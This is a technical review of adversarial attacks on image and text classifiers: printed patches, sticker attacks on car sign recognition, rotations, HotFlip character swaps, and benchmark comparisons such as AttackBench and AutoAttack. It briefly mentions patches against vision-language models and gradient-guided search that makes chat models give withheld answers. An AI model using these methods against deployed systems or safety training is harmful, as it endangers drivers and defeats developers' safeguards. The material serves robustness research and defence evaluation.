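A patch is sparse in L0 because most of the image stays the same. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, close to the 4% of pixels that JSMA changed on average on MNIST. But JSMA uses derivatives to select pixels from anywhere in one particular image, while the patch attacker optimises only the colours, since the position is random. A solid block is also much easier to print and photograph than scattered single pixels, which would have to line up with the pixels of the camera.

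Brown and colleagues tested their patches digitally on 400 images at each size. The patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster pasted in the same way, even on a network that hadn't been used to train them. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so a patch can determine the label by being more conspicuous to the network than anything else in the picture.

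### Printed patches in front of a camera

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, which the VGG16 network classified as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They had trained the patch on five networks, including VGG16, and printed it on a standard colour printer. A phone app whose network they hadn't used in training was harder to fool, and the patch had to fill a large part of the picture.

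One photograph doesn't show how often a patch works. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests in general for presenting isolated successes without a measure that allows fair comparison.

Yuan and Zhang tested this more systematically by attaching printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographing each object from about 305 positions. Each patch was designed to make the classifier, a vision transformer, predict a chosen class, and the attacker had full access to the classifier. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

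| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The gap between the 66.9% and the 0.2% above it is odd, and may arise because different objects dominate the two groups of photographs. The 0.2% still suggests that digital tests can overestimate success, because pasting a transformed copy of the patch onto the image predicted 59.9% from the same positions.

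Yuan and Zhang also compared training methods in 3D computer reconstructions of real scenes. Patches trained without random transformations hardly ever worked away from the original viewpoint. Random changes of position, size and perspective gave most of the improvement, while blur and noise alone gave almost none. The comparison didn't include lighting, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found in 540 iPhone frames that a printed patch became less effective as the light got brighter.

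### Cars and vision-language models

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to keep the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they made the stickers for two openly available detectors and relied on transfer. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and repeated each test three times.

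Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector succeeded every time, both against the stop sign in the same car, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, and still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign. If it works 95% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of approaches. But memory can't explain all the failures, because every attack also failed on the one car without it, and the car that twice missed the stop sign has it.

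Recent patches also target models that combine vision and language. In examples from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), one universal patch makes a CLIP model classify infrared pictures of people as zebras, giraffes or a frisbee, with up to 92.7% confidence. *PhysPatch* (2025) targets driving systems built on such models and uses a language model to find places in a street scene where someone could attach a patch.

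Much of the evidence on patches still comes from digital tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests its attack on seven detectors by adding patches to people in existing photographs. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) attacks BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 and acknowledges that its tests don't fully account for lighting, camera angle or sensor noise. Such results are weak evidence about printed patches, given what Yuan and Zhang found at steep angles.

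Defences can also work less well in the physical world. In the iPhone test, PAD, which had done well on digital images, often misidentified people as patches. Two other defences, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the patch's effect.

### Rotations and shifts

A slight shift of an image is hard to see, unlike most patches, but it can be large when measured by a norm. Suppose a handwritten 1 in MNIST is a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels high on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, though a person would see the same digit. This perturbation has an L0 norm of 40, an L2 norm of about 6.3 and an L∞ norm of 1, all at least as large as for the average successful JSMA attack on MNIST.

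Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for rotations (up to 30°) and shifts (up to about 10% of the image's width or height) that fool a network. A rotation and shift together have only three parameters, one angle and two distances, so the attacker can try a grid of 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
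|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of the whole grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random rotations and shifts was a stronger attack than taking 200 gradient steps on all three datasets, whereas gradient steps work better for pixel perturbations. The loss rises and falls many times as the image turns or moves, so gradient steps get stuck at low local maxima. Training against L∞ attacks didn't help much. It left the network with 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 1.2% on MNIST, where the ordinary network did better. Training on the worst of ten random changes and taking a vote over several transformed copies of each image worked much better, giving 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

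Changes much less noticeable than a 30° rotation can also alter a model's output. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the visible part of a photograph by one pixel, as if the camera had turned very slightly. The worst shift changed the predicted label for 6.5% of images with DINOv2, a large modern vision model, and for 14.6% with OpenCLIP. The models' internal representations were less stable than their labels, and for about 40% of images, a one-pixel shift changed which other picture of the same class the model rated as most similar.

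### What people notice

A perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can also be easier to see than one with a larger norm. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the median participant first noticed a PGD perturbation of a macaw picture at an L2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale. The median participant first noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey by the same amount at about 4,402. Averaged over the picture, these changes are roughly 2 brightness levels per value for PGD and 8.5 for the shift towards grey. An L2 limit between the two norms would allow visible PGD noise and rule out some greying that most people miss.

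Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm came closest to human judgement among the measures they tested, but none fitted it well. Structural similarity, which Guo and colleagues list among the standard measures of imperceptibility, didn't fit either. Sen and colleagues also examined 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms, half of them because other papers did.

Attacks with the same L∞ budget can also differ widely in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten people images from four attacks, all limited to 16/255. They marked 84% of the images from one attack as perturbed, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All the images were perturbed, but the participants had been told to pick exactly half. The figures therefore rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how many images people would spot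 without that instruction.

Some attackers don't limit their changes by a norm but try to make them look natural, for example by recolouring a wall. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) call the results unrestricted adversarial examples. Their definition requires people to give the altered image the same label and to rate it as hardly more modified than ordinary images. In a study with 346 participants, three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models all failed the second requirement. Removing the norm limit therefore doesn't ensure that changes go unnoticed, and researchers have to test this on people.

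### Swapping characters in text

Pixel norms have no direct equivalent in text, where an attacker can replace a letter but can't change it slightly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, still use gradients to choose the replacement. Their classifier receives each character as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing a with b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is

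∂loss/∂x_b − ∂loss/∂x_a

Suppose that at the last letter of "mood", the derivative of the loss is 0.2 for d, 0.9 for P and 0.5 for t. Changing d to P should then raise the loss by 0.7, and changing it to t should raise it by 0.3. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every possible swap in the text. Testing each swap directly would take a separate forward pass, or 13,800 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols. In a real example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted category of a news story from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

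To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and extends each by one more change. It can also insert or delete characters, which it treats as a series of swaps because an insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the word.

Like JSMA, HotFlip uses derivatives to rank changes, makes a few large ones, recomputes the derivatives afterwards and limits the number of changed features. In both attacks, the derivatives can predict the effect of a change poorly because the change is so large. But HotFlip needs only the gradient of one loss, because it aims for any wrong class, while JSMA's map separates the target class from the others. HotFlip's beam search can also drop a sequence of changes that started well but turned out badly, whereas JSMA can't undo an early choice.

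HotFlip was tested on a classifier that sorts news stories into four classes. By changing up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. It changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to get a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence. People could still sort the altered stories, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49% for the originals. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

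Swapping whole words is harder because it can change the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change a classifier's answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for only 2% of the reviews the classifier had classified correctly. Researchers have since applied gradient-guided text search to chat models, to find inputs that make them give answers their developers trained them to withhold.

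## How the attacks compare when tested on equal terms

The table lists the main attacks in their usual form. "Weights" means the attacker needs white-box access, "scores" are the class probabilities or logits, and a pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

| Attack | Norm | Attacker needs | Usual goal | Looks for | Main cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | L0 | Weights | Targeted | Smallest change, up to a limit | One backward pass per class, plus a search over pairs of pixels |
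| FGSM | L∞ | Weights | Either | Most damage in a fixed budget | One forward and one backward pass, once |
| PGD | L∞, L2 | Weights | Either | Most damage in a fixed budget | One forward and one backward pass |
| L-BFGS | L2 | Weights | Targeted | Smallest change | One forward and one backward pass, repeated for each c |
| DeepFool | L2, L∞ | Weights | Untargeted | Smallest change | One backward pass per class considered |
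| Carlini–Wagner | L0, L2, L∞ | Weights | Either | Smallest change | One forward and one backward pass, repeated for each c |
| σ-zero | L0 | Weights | Untargeted | Smallest change | One forward and one backward pass |
| Sparse-RS | L0 | Scores | Untargeted | Most damage in a fixed budget | One query |
| One-pixel attack | L0 | Scores | Either | Most damage in a fixed budget | One query per candidate |
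| ZOO | L2 | Scores | Either | Smallest change | Two queries per estimated derivative |
| Square Attack | L∞, L2 | Scores | Untargeted | Most damage in a fixed budget | One query |
| HopSkipJump | L2, L∞ | Label | Either | Smallest change | 100 queries or more |
| Universal perturbation | L∞, L2 | Weights | Untargeted | One change for most images | A DeepFool run for each image not yet fooled |
| Patch | None (limited area) | Weights | Targeted | One patch for any scene | One forward and one backward pass for several images |
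| Gaussian noise | None (σ sets the strength) | Nothing | Untargeted | Nothing | One random draw |

### Why published success rates don't rank attacks

JSMA's published success rate of 97% on MNIST and FastJSMA's 44% on CIFAR-10 come from tests with different goals, networks and pixel limits. When Gao and colleagues ran both attacks untargeted on the same network with the same pixel limit, they tied. The gap between the published figures is therefore not evidence that either attack is better.

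The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. Cinà and colleagues note in *AttackBench* that some methods need two passes per step, while others restart several times or tune their own settings as they run. Papers that give every attack 100 steps may therefore give one attack several times as much computation as another.

Papers also measure fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks differently. One paper might report that attack A fools the network on 60% of images at ε = 8/255, and another that attack B has a median distance of 6/255. B must then succeed on at least half the images at 8/255, but its success rate there could be 51% or 99%, so either attack could be stronger.

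### Building attacks from the same parts

One way to compare attacks fairly is to run them in the same framework and swap one part at a time. Sheatsley and colleagues divide an attack into a surface and a traveler. The surface uses the Jacobian, a loss, a saliency map and a norm to turn the network's derivatives into a direction for the next step. The traveler moves the image in that direction, using an optional random start, an optional change of variables (the tanh formula from the Carlini–Wagner attack) and an optimiser.

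JSMA and PGD look very different in their original papers, but here they are two settings of the same parts:

| Part | JSMA | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | Cross-entropy |
| Saliency map | JSMA's | None |
| Norm | L0 | L∞ |
| Random start | No | Yes |
| Change of variables | No | No |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps | Plain gradient steps |

The Jacobian is part of both attacks, since the gradient of PGD's loss is a weighted sum of its rows.

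The framework has four options for the loss (including none), three for the saliency map (JSMA's, DeepFool's or none), three for the norm and four for the optimiser. The random start and the change of variables can each be turned on or off. These options combine into 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. Sheatsley and colleagues ran all of them, untargeted, on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, two sets of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware.

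#### A different saliency map

To fit JSMA into an untargeted comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues changed its map to use the correct class instead of a target class. If αᵢ is the derivative of the correct class's output and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives for all other classes, the score is

0 if αᵢ and βᵢ have the same sign, and |αᵢ| × βᵢ otherwise

A pixel with α = −3 and β = 4 scores 12, so the attack brightens it. A pixel with α = 3 and β = −4 scores −12, so the attack darkens it. The L0 rule then changes only the pixel with the largest absolute score. Because the altered version can move pixels in either direction, more single pixels qualify than under the original conditions. It is closer to the non-targeted variants of Wiyatno and Xu than to the 2015 attack, and its results don't carry over directly to targeted JSMA.

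#### What the saliency map contributed

Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget each attack needed to push an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy below 1%. The altered JSMA needed a budget of 17% of the pixels, or about 133. This is far more than the 4% average in the original paper, partly because the budget has to be large enough for nearly all images, including hard ones.

JSMA came 30th of the 192 L0 attacks in the published tables (the text says 32nd, but the attacks from 28th to 33rd are tied). The full ranking includes attacks that differ from JSMA only in the saliency map, the optimiser or both. Their budgets, as a share of the pixels, were:

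| | Plain gradient steps | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA's map | 17% | 13% |
| DeepFool's map | 13% | 10% |
| No map | 12% | 10% |

Without a saliency map, the attack changes the pixel with the largest effect on the correct class's logit. With either optimiser, this worked better than JSMA's product of α and β, and with Adam it matched the best L0 attack in the study.

When Sheatsley and colleagues look at the whole range of budgets, they reach a different conclusion, that JSMA's map is likely to beat DeepFool's for L0 attacks on MNIST. The two findings needn't conflict, since an attack can do well on most images and still need a large budget for the last few. The case against using any map is stronger. Across all datasets and norms, using no map was better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons between using a map and not using one.

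#### No best attack

To compare the attacks over all budgets, Sheatsley and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget. They ranked each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and this lower limit. In some rankings they also added computing time to the budget, which penalises attacks that need the full Jacobian. No single attack was best at every budget.

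This measure avoids an odd result from the 1% test. DeepFool lowered the MNIST network's accuracy sharply with very small perturbations, but never quite got it below 1%. DeepFool's required budget therefore counted as infinite, and it ranked behind attacks that needed far larger changes for most images.

The rankings changed with the dataset and how the network was trained. The ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST network, measured by L2, had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. L0 rankings were similar on most datasets, which makes the MNIST result for JSMA more informative, but CIFAR-10 rankings resembled none of the others.

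The change of variables made attacks perform worse in all 86 significant comparisons. A random start helped in 61% of its significant comparisons but did severe harm under L0, because it changes nearly every pixel before the attack begins. On MNIST, L0 attacks with a random start either had to change at least 60% of the pixels to reach the 1% mark or never reached it. The study is a weaker guide to the Carlini–Wagner attack as a whole, because Sheatsley and colleagues thought its binary search for c took too much computation and modified the attack.

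### Equal computation for every attack

AttackBench compares 102 published implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. A wrapper around each network counts forward and backward passes. After 2,000 passes for an image, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't improve further. It also saves the best adversarial example found, since some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

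Fixed-budget attacks must split the 2,000 passes across ten runs. The benchmark doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and lower limit, then narrows the gap by binary search.

#### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, and A* the same area for these smallest distances. The score is

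(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best distances bring accuracy to zero. The same score follows from adding up, over all correctly classified images, how far each distance falls below ε₀.

Suppose the smallest known distances for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so ε₀ is 0.4. These distances fall below ε₀ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 0.5. An attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 has a total of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 and scores 0.4/0.5 = 80%.

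The score can leave out failures on difficult images. An attack that matches the best distances for the first two images but fails on the third still scores 100%, because the third adds nothing to either total. This may be why VFGA, a sparse attack that needs very few backward passes, scored 71.2% on ImageNet although it fooled the networks on only 63.6% of images. The score is therefore best read alongside the success rate.

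#### The leading attacks

In the revised version of the study, Cinà and colleagues report these leaders:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for L1, 90.9% | APGD for L1 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% each | – | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD |

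APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. PDPGD searches for the smallest change that fools the network, updating the perturbation and the weight on its loss together.

Under L∞, newer attacks have improved little on the basic iterative method of 2016, whose best implementation scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10. FGSM scored 62.9%. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its raw size doesn't determine the step, and every first-place attack varies its step size as it runs.

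The benchmark lists JSMA among its attacks but reports no score for it. The L0 ranking covers only six implementations of five attacks and leaves out Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD. Three of the benchmark's creators also created σ-zero. σ-zero's lead within this group is large enough to be convincing, but it did much worse than other sparse attacks in the earlier tests with a fixed number of whole pixels.

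#### Faults in the code

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, an open-source library, scored about 26%. The ART version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before testing small budgets.

The original code isn't always better. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under L2, against 36.2% for the original, and 97% under L∞, against 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and a ratio of logit differences in AdvLib.

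Some implementations of these attacks crash. The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if any image in a batch is still classified correctly after the first stage. DeepFool in Torchattacks can fail on certain labels, and the L0 version of FMN in Foolbox can fail while projecting the perturbation. Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack runs, but it fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 43% of images with no limit on the L∞ distance. Pintor and colleagues had found the same attack to be among the best, so the low figure is probably due to the code or its settings.

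### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A developer who wants to test a defence needs a strong attack that works without much tuning. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss. Each step includes part of the previous one, and the attack halves its step size when progress stalls.
2. Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio, a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.
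3. A targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack.
4. Square Attack, the only one of the four that uses no gradients.

In its untargeted form, the second loss is

−(Z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, this loss is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. In the distilled network with logits 200, 100 and 0, it is −100/200, also −0.5. Unlike cross-entropy, it therefore keeps a usable gradient there.

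*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration of what the first two attacks add to plain PGD. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, 29 remained correct. APGD with cross-entropy left 27, and one of those failed under APGD with the logit ratio, so robust accuracy fell from 58% under PGD to 52%. With only 50 images, the sampling error is about seven percentage points. On the whole test set, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under the full AutoAttack. That figure is higher even though the attack is stronger, which is another reason not to compare results on different images.

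Zou and colleagues report results for all four stages on the classifier that they trained with rewards:

| | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | Boundary attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Training with rewards | 16.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% |

Each figure is almost certainly a running total, the accuracy left after that attack and all the earlier ones, although it has been treated as the accuracy under that attack alone. The figures never rise from left to right, and the boundary attack's figure equals the one before it for all four networks in the study. If the figures are running totals, the boundary attack broke no further images and Square Attack broke about 2% more.

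### The most robust networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its published model tables, whose newest entries date from 2024, have these networks in first place:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
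| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that uses the whole L∞ budget can have an L2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. The higher figure for L2 therefore doesn't mean that L2 attacks are easier to resist.

Robustness to L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 has improved steadily but slowly. The best networks in the tables reached 59.5% accuracy under attack in 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. For about a fifth of the test images, the 2024 network is right on the original but wrong on a version perturbed within the budget.

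A high rank is also weak evidence that a network resists other kinds of change. The leaderboard has no L0 category, and networks trained against L∞ attacks do badly against the strongest sparse attacks. Croce and colleagues also tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with severe artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three with L∞ training classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

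### What an adaptive attack adds

Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A weak attack can give a limit far above the true value, as PGD did for Zou and colleagues' network.

AutoAttack makes this kind of mistake less likely, but it runs the same four attacks against every defence. Sheatsley and colleagues warn that it may fail where an attack designed by an expert for that defence would succeed. Such an adaptive attack starts from how the defence works and removes whatever stops the search, as Carlini and Wagner's version of JSMA did for distilled networks.

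Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two experts may produce attacks of very different strength, so they make a poor standard test. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict which defences can enter the leaderboard. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. Defences that break these rules often only mask gradients. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, because they want the leaderboard to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

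Adaptive AutoAttack, which Sheatsley and colleagues describe, automates part of the work by searching for a suitable combination of base attack, loss and extras such as random restarts for each defence. It can combine only the parts it has, so a person may still need to work out how to get round a defence with a new kind of obstacle.

Developers can also tune their defences too closely to the standard attacks. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with other attacks as well, because they found that few implementations come close to the best known distances. Even a careful adaptive attack can't prove that no adversarial example exists. A lower limit on robust accuracy requires a certificate, such as one from randomized smoothing. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best attack for the same budget.

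## Where surveys place these attacks

Researchers may use surveys to choose a varied set of attacks, but surveys classify attacks in different ways and sometimes use the same word with different meanings. Some also describe JSMA incorrectly.

### The 2015 taxonomy

In the paper that introduced JSMA, Papernot and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. They list four goals, in order of increasing difficulty:

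1. Confidence reduction: making the network less sure of its answer, even if the answer stays the same.
2. Misclassification: making the network predict any wrong class.
3. Targeted misclassification: producing any input that the network puts in a chosen class.
4. Source/target misclassification: altering a particular input so that the network puts it in a chosen class.

They also describe five levels of knowledge, roughly from the most to the least:

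1. Training data and network architecture: the attacker knows everything about the network and how its developers trained it, including the loss function.
2. Network architecture: the attacker knows the layers, activation functions, weights and biases.
3. Training data: the attacker has similar data but doesn't know the network's design.
4. Oracle: the attacker can submit inputs and see the network's answers.
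5. Samples: the attacker has a record of inputs and answers but can't choose the inputs.

JSMA uses knowledge of the network architecture to attempt source/target misclassification, which is also the goal of L-BFGS. Papernot and colleagues cite the "fooling images" of Nguyen and co-authors as an example of targeted misclassification. People can't recognise these images, but a network confidently labels them as objects such as televisions.

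Most later attacks also fit this scheme. An untargeted PGD attack is meant to cause misclassification and requires knowledge of the network architecture. The taxonomy includes the loss function only at the highest level of knowledge, but a PGD attacker doesn't have to know which loss the developers used, because any suitable loss will do.

ZOO and HopSkipJump both treat the network as an oracle, but ZOO needs the class scores, while HopSkipJump needs only the label. The taxonomy does not include this distinction. Papernot and colleagues suggest dividing oracle attackers only by how many queries they are allowed to make, or how fast.

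The order of the levels is approximate. An attacker who has similar training data can train a substitute network but can't query the target, and doesn't clearly know more or less than an attacker who has oracle access but may have no data. The attacks on Amazon and Google combined a substitute network with queries to the target. A single draw of Gaussian noise falls outside the scheme because it requires no knowledge of the network.

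### What later surveys sort by

The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* compares 15 methods, mainly for attacking image classifiers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) covers attacks alongside ways to verify, test and explain networks. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) focuses on attacks that help malicious programs evade detection. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) is written with security systems in mind, and Guo and colleagues cover computer vision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, AI 100-2, which has a 2025 edition.

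| Survey | Main ways of sorting attacks |
|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples* | Knowledge, goal, number of steps, norm, and whether one perturbation serves many images |
| Huang and colleagues | Kind of change to the input, then algorithm |
| Aryal and colleagues | Type of file, then algorithm, with a separate threat model for knowledge, goal and stage |
| Pauling and colleagues | Stage, security goal, knowledge and number of steps, then algorithm |
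| Guo and colleagues | Knowledge, mechanism, goal, and whether the attack changes pixels, physical objects or internal features |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of AI system, stage, goal, capabilities and knowledge |

"Stage" here means the point at which the attacker interferes. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, while an evasion attack, such as JSMA, changes the input to a trained model.

Aryal and colleagues also list 19 earlier surveys and how each sorts attacks. Seven sort by algorithm, alone or with another property, and two by the attacker's knowledge. The list never mentions norms. It describes *Adversarial Examples* as sorting by algorithm, although that survey's main table uses nine properties, including the norm.

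The next table shows where five of the surveys put particular attacks.

| Survey | JSMA | Gaussian noise | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Query attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples* | White-box, targeted, L2 | No entry | No entry, but includes the basic iterative method | White-box, targeted, all three norms | ZOO and one-pixel attack, as black-box |
| Huang and colleagues | Grouped with L-BFGS, FGSM and DeepFool | No section of its own | No section of its own | Same group as JSMA | No section of their own |
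| Aryal and colleagues | Black-box | No entry | No entry, but includes the basic iterative method | White-box, all three norms | ZOO, as black-box, and one-pixel attack, as gradient-free |
| Pauling and colleagues | White-box, targeted | Absent | Only as part of adversarial training | Absent | Only in the definition of black-box attacks |
| Guo and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Gradient-based, changes pixels | Absent | Only named, under black-box attacks |

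NIST puts PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack under white-box evasion. It puts query attacks under black-box evasion and divides them by whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, a distinction the 2015 taxonomy lacks. JSMA belongs with PGD under white-box evasion, since it uses the weights of a trained model to alter an input.

A survey that omits an attack can also mislead readers about defences. Pauling and colleagues report the early success of defensive distillation and a later black-box FGSM attack that got past it. Because they leave out the Carlini–Wagner attack, readers don't learn that white-box attacks defeat the defence too.

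Guo and colleagues' chapter on pixel changes mainly covers FGSM and attacks derived from it, such as PGD and the versions with momentum. Readers who rely on it could easily conclude that pixel attacks always make small changes across the whole image.

### Is JSMA gradient-based?

Papernot and colleagues contrast JSMA, which uses no loss function, with earlier methods based on gradients. Aryal and colleagues repeat this contrast and say that JSMA replaces gradient descent with the forward derivative. Three subsections later, they write that all the attacks discussed so far, including JSMA, depend on gradients.

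JSMA can reasonably be classed as gradient-based or not. Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one class output, so JSMA is gradient-based if the term covers any derivative with respect to the input, but not if it requires a loss function. The distinction matters little in practice for the softmax version, which picks the same pixels as the gradient of a targeted loss would. Sheatsley and colleagues avoid the question by treating the loss and the saliency map as separate parts of an attack.

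Guo and colleagues divide attacks more broadly into gradient-based or optimisation-based attacks, which work on one image or perturbation at a time, and attacks that train a generative model to produce adversarial examples. JSMA clearly belongs with the gradient-based attacks, although the survey doesn't mention it.

A related division in *Adversarial Examples*, between attacks that minimise the perturbation and those that only keep it within a limit, fits JSMA less well. The survey puts JSMA in the first group. JSMA stops as soon as it succeeds, but it also has a fixed limit and never undoes unnecessary pixel changes, so "minimise" overstates what it does.

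### Where noise fits

Software libraries include Gaussian noise among their attacks, though some researchers classify it as a corruption. The surveys mostly leave it out. They organise attacks by how the attacker chooses a perturbation, so random noise has no obvious place in them.

The malware survey by Aryal and colleagues describes a 2018 study that tested several ways to fool MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. The methods included inserting random bytes into programs and inserting bytes chosen with gradients. Like noise in tests on images, the random bytes can serve as a baseline for measuring how much of the effect comes from the choice of bytes.

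### White-box and grey-box

*Adversarial Examples* defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its training data. Pauling and colleagues adopt this definition, citing that survey. Guo and colleagues require the attacker to know only the architecture and the weights.

The narrower definition suits the attacks in these surveys better. Developers often release a model's weights but not its training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run JSMA, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack at full strength, but wouldn't count as a white-box attacker if the definition required access to the training data.

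NIST's general definitions create the same problem. NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge, including of the training data, and gives an attacker who knows the weights but not the training data as an example of grey-box. Taken literally, this makes JSMA a grey-box attack, even though NIST discusses PGD, which needs the same information, under white-box evasion.

Other surveys use "grey-box" for attackers who know much less. Pauling and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the basic architecture but not the weights. Guo and colleagues also include attackers who have similar training data. Aryal and colleagues count grey-box attacks as a type of black-box attack in which the attacker also knows how well the model performs, such as its accuracy or which classes it tends to confuse.

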